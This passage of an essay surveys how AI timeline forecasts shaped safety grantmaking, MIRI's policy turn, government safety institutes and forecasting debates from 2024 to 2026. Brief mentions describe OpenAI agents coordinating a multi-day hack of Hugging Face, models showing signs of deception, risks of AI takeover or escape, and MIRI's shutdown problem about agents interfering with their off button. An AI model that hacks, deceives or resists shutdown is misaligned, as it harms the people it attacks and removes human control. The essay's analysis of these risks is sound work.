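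*AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* reports that as their timelines shortened, Coefficient Giving's grantmakers put more effort into finding gaps, recruiting founders and helping them start new organisations, rather than waiting for applications. One idea was a credible scorecard for AI companies. New organisations need months to hire people and make plans, and Coefficient Giving treated this delay as a reason to give money immediately, because a group could do more with it now than with the same sum in two years.

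The largest grants don't fit the idea that a short deadline favours small, quick experiments. Coefficient Giving's biggest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation under Geoffrey Irving that would expand "rigorous alignment research". Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI safely when it might be untrustworthy, received more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, received $68 million over three. The head of this grantmaking believed that most of the work would be worth doing even if timelines were long. If so, the shorter forecasts affected the size and speed of the grants more than their subjects.

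The Long-Term Future Fund closed in 2026. EA Funds reported that the fund had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million, or about $43,000 each on average. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, started with about $1 million. The new name is weak evidence of a shift to a nearer horizon, since EA Funds chose a new identity partly because people associated the old one so closely with the departing team.

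### MIRI tries to gain time

MIRI also expected AGI soon, but it decided to put less effort into technical research. In a poll of most of its researchers in autumn 2023, the median forecast was 9 years until AGI. The mean was 14.6 years, partly because one person forecast 52. MIRI (2024) announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. It wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people or, if they weren't ready to, to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical ability to stop dangerous projects later.

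MIRI had reversed course before. Its founders at first wanted to build such AI as quickly as possible because they believed greater intelligence would bring greater morality. The institute turned its attention to the dangers around 2003.

MIRI said it made the latest change because it had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and because the public had responded to its warnings better than it expected. Yudkowsky's article in *Time* was the magazine's most-read page for a week, and the leader of the US Senate opened a forum on AI by asking participants how likely they thought doomsday was. Later in 2024, MIRI wrote that alignment research, including its own, had "gone far too slowly to prevent disaster".

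MIRI and Open Philanthropy had similar timelines, since nine years is about the same as "within a decade". They chose differently because they disagreed about how much time the research would need. If AGI is 9 years away and a solution needs 30, a few more grants will not make up the 21-year shortfall, and the remaining option is to delay AGI. Open Philanthropy thought some research would be useful after a year or two, so it could fund that research without knowing how long a complete solution would take.

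MIRI's announcement included a dissent from one staff member, who thought that research was still what MIRI did best and that it should work on safety standards and on technical arguments for regulators, government advisers and the heads of laboratories. They expected little success with regulation in the next one to three years. A reader objected more harshly that MIRI would discourage people from technical research without influencing politicians. That would be the worst result, but nobody seems to have checked whether fewer people entered the field because of MIRI.

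In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published a bestselling book whose title states its argument, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI's governance researchers wrote a draft treaty to go with it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) proposed to halt dangerous advances while letting people keep using AI that is already safe. MIRI (2025) reported that by the end of that year it had about seven people working on communications, and that members of Congress had told it the book influenced their thinking. It acknowledged that it was too early to say whether this would lead to action.

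Donors' response was mixed. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that MIRI had raised $3.4 million of its $6 million goal by the end of December. More than half of the roughly 350 donors were new, but they gave only 38% of the money from individuals. An anonymous donor then added $2.9 million, and Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million. Since Moskovitz also funds Coefficient Giving, he was paying both for research to make advanced AI safe and for a campaign to stop its development. MIRI expected to spend about $8 million in 2026, and Coefficient Giving expected to spend over $1 billion.

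### Safety becomes security

Governments changed their language in the opposite direction from MIRI. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government wanted it to concentrate on threats such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, fraud and child abuse, and set up a team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office. The institute would not focus on freedom of speech or bias, though its 2023 list of things to test had included biased answers.

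The United States went further in June, when the Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre would still test models through voluntary agreements with companies, mainly for risks that officials could demonstrate, such as help with hacking or weapons. It would also look for security problems in foreign AI and oppose foreign rules that burdened American companies. Civil rights groups had wanted the institute to keep a broad definition of safety, but it did not.

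Fairness research lost more government support than research on catastrophic risk did. The British institute dropped bias from its priorities but continued research on losing control of AI under its new name, as Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) mentions. The change of American administration in January 2025 is a likelier cause than anything the extinction campaigners did, since the American government had also turned against the word "safety". The shift therefore supports the distraction claim less than it first appears to. Officials could still treat AI as urgent when the danger came from hackers, terrorists or a rival country.

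Opposition to safety rules had been growing. Open Philanthropy described a better organised lobby against them in 2024, and noted that France had renamed the next international summit the AI Action Summit and sidelined safety. It wondered whether some safety advocates had overstepped and helped to provoke the reaction.

By October 2025, Open Philanthropy was also grouping "safety and security" together. It told donors that they had "a narrow window of opportunity", because models were beginning to match virologists on some tasks and to show signs of deception. It estimated that its advice could make their money 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as the last dollars given by Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Most of its reasons for wanting more donors are good, but they would apply in any year and so don't show that the window is closing. For example, other donors could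 support groups that Good Ventures would not, and charities working on policy look more independent if they have several funders.

### The predictions so far

The story in *AI 2027* gave dates and numbers that its writers could check. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on what they could measure was about 65% as fast as in the story.

| Prediction for 2025 | In the story | In reality |
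|---|---|---|
| Best score on a test of fixing real software problems, by the middle of the year | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June | October |
| Its lead over American rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The story's rapid advance to superintelligence runs from January to December 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that speed, it would run from 32 to 51 months after publication (21/0.65 and 33/0.65), or from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, so they preferred a range of mid-2028 to mid-2030.

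The 65% is less exact than it looks. It rests on 15 predictions, seven of them about computing power. A simple average of all 15 gives 75%, but the graders gave each category equal weight, which lowered the figure to 65%. One result also depends on which version of their forecast they use. They had predicted the length of programming tasks, measured by how long a person takes, that AI could complete 80% of the time. Progress was slightly faster than their model had implied but only 66% as fast as their published graph showed, because the graph contained an error.

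They were most wrong about how much AI would speed up AI research. A randomised trial found that experienced programmers took longer when they could use the AI tools of early 2025, and the graders lowered their estimate of the tools' effect. Revenue grew faster than in the story, and one of the graders wrote in a reply on Second Thoughts that it was even further ahead by May 2026.

Their timelines lengthened during 2025. In February 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of programming was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. By the middle of the year, AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported slightly shorter timelines and somewhat more confidence in them. In July, the group also published a proposal for handling the arrival of advanced AI, which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) presented.

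Hobbhahn's timeline has held up well so far, though its most important date, 2027, is still to come. For 2026 he expected AI to manage eight-hour machine learning engineering tasks and occasionally to produce high-quality new research. Coefficient Giving mentions that OpenAI's agents coordinated a hack of another AI company, Hugging Face, over several days. Agents that can work together for days are at least as persistent as he predicted, although hacking isn't the same as research.

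Most forecasters expected AGI to take longer than two years. *Situational Awareness a Two-Year Scorecard* records that in February 2026 about 2,000 forecasters on Metaculus gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. Elon Musk predicted an earlier date, the end of 2026, which was less than a month away at the start of December. On the Metaculus forecast, a three-year project begun in early 2026 had about a 75% chance of finishing before AGI, and a seven-year project about 50%. Researchers who dropped projects that would take more than two years were preparing for a case that these forecasters considered possible but unlikely.

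## 2024 to 2026: the case for slower research

In April 2025, the month *AI 2027* appeared, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* with the Knight First Amendment Institute. They forecast nearly the opposite, expecting AI to change the world as much as electricity did, but over decades. Others expected advanced AI fairly soon but still saw reasons to fund slow work. Some thought they could achieve more if AI came later than expected, and some wanted to prepare theory that AI could then finish.

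### Fast progress, slow effects

Narayanan and Kapoor divide technological change into four stages: someone invents a method, companies turn it into products, people start using the products, and organisations rebuild their work around them. Their argument doesn't depend on how fast AI methods improve, because AI helps or hurts people only when someone uses it. Factories got little from electricity until their owners redesigned them around production lines, nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. A program can learn chess in hours by playing itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because they couldn't safely learn by trial and error.

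If the harmful effects of powerful AI take years to spread after it arrives, people who plan research around its arrival are using the wrong deadline. Suppose such AI is *C* years away, its harmful effects take another *D* years to spread as people adopt it, and the research takes *L* years. Researchers then have *C* + *D* − *L* years to spare. If AI is three years away, adoption takes twenty years and the research takes fifteen, they have 3 + 20 − 15 = 8 years to spare. Without the adoption period, they would finish twelve years late.

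But *D* depends on the harm. It may be decades for mass unemployment and close to zero for a cyberattack. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a May 2026 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, writing that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt anything. Their case against emergency measures therefore also needs the premise that societies can defend themselves well enough without controlling who has powerful AI.

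They call this approach resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. A model can't detect whether a persuasive email it is asked to write is for marketing or fraud, so they would rather improve email filters than restrict the model. They would screen orders for synthetic DNA to guard against biological weapons. They point out that fuzzers, programs that search software for flaws far faster than any person, have been free to download for years and ended up mainly helping defenders. They admit that the early internet was less reassuring, because for a time 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites.

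Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that restrictions last. Models that anyone can download are only months behind the best private ones. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted a model with unusual hacking ability to selected organisations so that they could secure their software first. In June it released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards. Two months is short, but it may be enough to repair the worst flaws in a widely used program. Narayanan and Kapoor called the early-access scheme important but insufficient, since schools, hospitals and small government agencies also need help.

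The argument's weak point is that resilience depends on the same slow institutions that are supposed to delay AI's effects. A follow-up from September 2025, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, notes that air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century. A government that can't replace its radar systems in fifty years will not be able to secure every hospital within three years. The argument therefore supports starting slow defensive work immediately, rather than waiting, and rejecting shortcuts such as licences for AI models.

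### The reply from the short-deadline side

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, answered in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Its main objection is that the most aggressive users, not the most cautious, set the pace of adoption. Hospitals took years to buy software that predicts sepsis, but the reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without asking their hospitals. Another study found that the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

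Narayanan and Kapoor had already questioned figures like these. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Both sides can be right, because a doctor who consults a chatbot only once a week still counts as a user.

A better objection is that AI laboratories adopt their own models at once, so *D* is close to zero for AI research. The AI Futures Project expects AI to start improving itself within 2 to 10 years of its reply, and then to become capable enough to overcome the other obstacles, for instance by persuading officials to cut red tape. It agrees that this would be gradual if measured in small enough steps, but the overall change would still be steep.

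In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor said self-improvement was not a crux for them, because many of the limits on AI lie outside the AI system and a better design can't remove them. Ten months later, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to machine learning researchers in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) said their framework was correct "unless and until" there was a discontinuity, such as one caused by self-improvement. He still thought no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. But the exception is the case Hobbhahn and *AI 2027* tell people to prepare for, so the disagreement now depends much more on how likely a discontinuity is.

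The essay also calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and research might show this. Narayanan and Kapoor compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question. The AI Futures Project complains that the label is a way to set the risk aside, but it can equally be a reason to study the risk first, as astronomers did with the asteroid. Narayanan and Kapoor do want governments to fund research that reduces uncertainty. They concede that some policies can't suit both views. For example, making powerful models widely available would help defenders against criminals but would be a mistake if a model might escape human control.

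### What AI did in 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor made a testable prediction that AI would not "meaningfully outperform" trained people at forecasting political events, especially teams with simple software tools. They think human performance at this task is already near the limit that chance allows. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared a team of the ten best forecasting bots with a team of ten professionals on the prediction site Metaculus. A score of zero means a tie, and a negative score means the bots lost.

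| Season | Bot team's average score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The gap in the last row is far too small to distinguish from chance. The four best individual forecasters that summer were still people, but AI systems took the top two places in the separate Metaculus Cup, which ended in September. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reports another tie, on a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that the best models couldn't compete with the best people.

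The prediction narrowly survived 2026. The bots' scores should level off around zero if chance sets the limit and keep rising if it doesn't, but two seasons near zero fit either pattern. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) believes that AI has already won, partly because the founder of a forecasting company told him its AI had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market. He met the founder at a prediction market conference, where people whose AI had lost money were presumably underrepresented.

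The two made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. They objected to a well-known test that asked people to give up a £20 bonus to charity, because many people would do that anyway. The objection is reasonable, but it makes the prediction hard to test, because no ethics committee will let researchers persuade volunteers to do themselves serious harm.

The economy has looked normal so far. In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson asked whether AI was normal (Thompson, 2026, *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*). According to Narayanan and Kapoor, he agreed with them about jobs, because American growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and even occupations that seemed easy to automate were adding workers. He disagreed with them about safety, because he thought the danger justified extraordinary regulation. The economic figures are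 weak evidence for choosing between Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast and *AI 2027*, since the rapid advance in *AI 2027* doesn't begin until 2027.

Cybersecurity fits the view of AI as a normal technology less well. OpenAI's agents hacked another AI company over several days, and the attack did not require slow organisational change first, such as redesigning factories. Narayanan and Kapoor expect incidents like this during the transition, but their response relies on defences that they say governments have barely begun to fund.

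### When later work counts for more

Someone who expects advanced AI soon may still do more good by preparing for it to come late. Owen Cotton-Barratt's model of 2015 mostly pointed the other way, because fewer people would have time to prepare for an early arrival. A research group has since added a factor that he left out, how good the future would be if the work succeeded. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) considers AI research becoming fully automated in 2027, 2035 or 2045. For work that tries to stop AI from seizing power, its reasoning comes to this:

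value of work on a scenario = *p* × *r* × *v*

Here *p* is the chance of the scenario, *r* is how much the work would reduce the risk of an AI takeover, and *v* is the expected value of the future if no takeover happens. Two researchers, Mia and Will, each estimated *v* by multiplying four probabilities. These are Mia's, and each assumes that the conditions above it hold.

| Condition | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
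|---|---|---|---|
| No tiny group gains control of almost all resources | 76% | 80% | 75% |
| No other global catastrophe, such as a war or pandemic | 97% | 96% | 95% |
| Enough people with good values have power | 57% | 65% | 55% |
| People don't fix on bad ideas or fail to bargain with one another | 50% | 55% | 40% |
| All four | 21% | 27% | 16% |

Forethought gives 14% for the last figure, but Mia's numbers multiply to about 16%. Will's totals are much lower, at 4.4%, 6.8% and 4.3%, but also peak in 2035. An early arrival makes it easier for a few people to seize power, while a late one gives authoritarian governments, especially China's, more influence. By Mia's figures, work aimed at 2027 would have to reduce the risk by 29% more than work aimed at 2035 for each to be worth as much in its own scenario. By Will's figures, it would have to reduce the risk by 54% more.

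How likely AI is to arrive early also matters. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and that Daniel Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. Suppose, for simplicity, that AI arrives either early, with Mia's value for 2027, or late, with her value for 2035.

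- At Erdil's 20%, work on the early case must reduce risk (0.8 × 0.27)/(0.2 × 0.21) = 5.1 times as much as work on the late case to be worth choosing.
- At even odds, it must reduce risk 1.3 times as much.
- At 70%, the late case is the unlikely one. It still deserves the effort if work there reduces risk more than (0.7 × 0.21)/(0.3 × 0.27) = 1.8 times as much.

A donor might reach that last threshold by waiting. Forethought says that the effective altruism community has grown by 10% to 25% a year. At that rate, its resources would multiply by 2.1 to 6 from 2027 to 2035. But if the resources of everyone else working on the problem grow just as fast, the donor's share stays the same. The advantage of waiting then disappears, on Cotton-Barratt's assumption that each doubling of effort helps equally.

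Forethought doesn't recommend slow research for everyone, and its argument supports patience more strongly for donors than for researchers. It thinks experienced people who can start work immediately should probably prepare for an early arrival, when there would be plenty of money but too few of them. It advises funders to look towards 2035, because new organisations take time to spend large sums well. People trying to improve the future in other ways, such as preventing coups, should tentatively plan for 2045.

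The numbers are also fragile. Mia described three of her four sets of probabilities as "illegible guesses", and the two researchers wrote that 2027 could have come first if they had made the estimates "on a different day". Much of the gap between 2035 and 2045 depends on how likely China is to take the lead and what it would do if it did, and nobody can forecast either with much confidence.

Another reason to concentrate on the near case is that researchers can study it. *Big Picture AI Safety* summarises interviews with 17 AI safety experts in 2023 and early 2024. Seven expected the first human-level AI to resemble existing language models, and two of those would work on that possibility however likely it was, since nobody can experiment on a design that doesn't exist. Four others expected something quite different. One of them, Daniel Filan, recalled that many people had once expected general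 AI to look like AlphaGo, because that was the exciting system of the time. MIRI had based some of its shorter timeline forecasts on AlphaGo in 2017, and language models became the dominant approach within a few years.

### Leaving the theory to AI

By late 2026, AI systems were proving major theorems and writing most of the code at leading laboratories. De Neufville changed his mind about forecasting partly because models could now solve important open problems in mathematics. If AI can do that, perhaps people should stop working on slow alignment theory and leave it to AI. Jan Leike planned something like this at OpenAI in 2023, and Hobbhahn postponed most work on much more powerful systems for the same reason.

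Forethought adds the economic argument that once AI can do a researcher's job, a funder can employ as many equally skilled copies as it can afford, without recruiting or training anyone. Relying on AI researchers requires a period when the AI is capable but people still control it, and Forethought thinks this period will probably last longer if AI arrives late. The approach would then work best in the cases where people also have the most time to develop the theory themselves.

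The opposite conclusion is that people need to specify the theory now, because an AI can't prove a system is safe until someone has defined "safe". MIRI's shutdown problem is a small example. An AI mathematician could have proved in seconds that an agent indifferent to being switched off gains nothing by interfering with its off button, and a proof checker would have found no mistake. But someone still had to ask whether the designers wanted indifference, since it also leaves the agent with no reason to keep the button working.

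The value of an early start depends on which parts of the research AI can speed up. Suppose that a research programme needs five years to find the right definitions and then ten years to prove things about them, and that in three years AI will be able to do the proofs 20 times as fast.

| | Start now | Wait three years for AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up only the proofs | 5 + 10/20 = 5.5 years | 3 + 5 + 10/20 = 8.5 years |
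| AI speeds up everything | 3 + 2/20 + 10/20 = 3.6 years | 3 + 15/20 = 3.75 years |

Starting now saves three years in the first case and about two months in the second. Adding AI researchers won't remove the difference if each definition depends on the one before. *How much to optimize for the short timelines scenario* illustrates this with the saying that nine women can't have a baby in one month.

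The evidence available in 2026 is closer to the first case. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a growing gap between what AI can do when success is easy to check and what it can do on open-ended tasks. They had the best AI agents do AI research and write papers about it, and expert reviewers rejected the papers. AI is better suited to working on a famous conjecture, because mathematicians already agree on what it says and what would count as a proof.

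This evidence could soon be out of date. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test with better models, and forecasting bots closed a gap of 20 points in a year. But even AI systems that were good at research would need people to check their work. Filan asked his interviewer to imagine that Google could hire an infinite number of graduates. He thought it still couldn't automate the company, because it would soon run out of people to supervise them.

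### Who pays for slow work

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set aside £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a programme announced in 2024 and meant to divide the work between human researchers and AI. Researchers were to describe part of the world mathematically, such as an electricity network, and state what must never happen in it. An AI would then propose how to run the network and supply a proof that its proposal met those conditions, and a much simpler program could check the proof. Because the scheme depends on the quality of the description, the slow human work comes first.

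The AI Security Institute started a second programme, the Alignment Project, in July 2025 with £15 million from several governments, companies and charities. It offered grants of up to £1 million and invited applications from fields such as complexity theory and economics as well as machine learning. The two programmes together came to £74 million, less than a third of what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in August 2026 alone. Coefficient Giving's $160 million for Geoffrey Irving's new organisation also exceeds that total, so whether the money goes to theory or experiments could matter more to slow research than anything the British government does.

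Agent foundations in MIRI's original sense has much less money. MIRI spends its small budget on politics first, and Open Philanthropy had set a high bar for funding applications in the subject. The US National Science Foundation ran a safety programme with Open Philanthropy's help, but it was for machine learning systems.

In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan founded the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab, an organisation for slow work on institutions. It plans to study how AI affects jobs and how to make society more resilient. The first question on its research agenda is how to measure progress towards AI that improves itself, so that people get early warning if the slow forecast is wrong.
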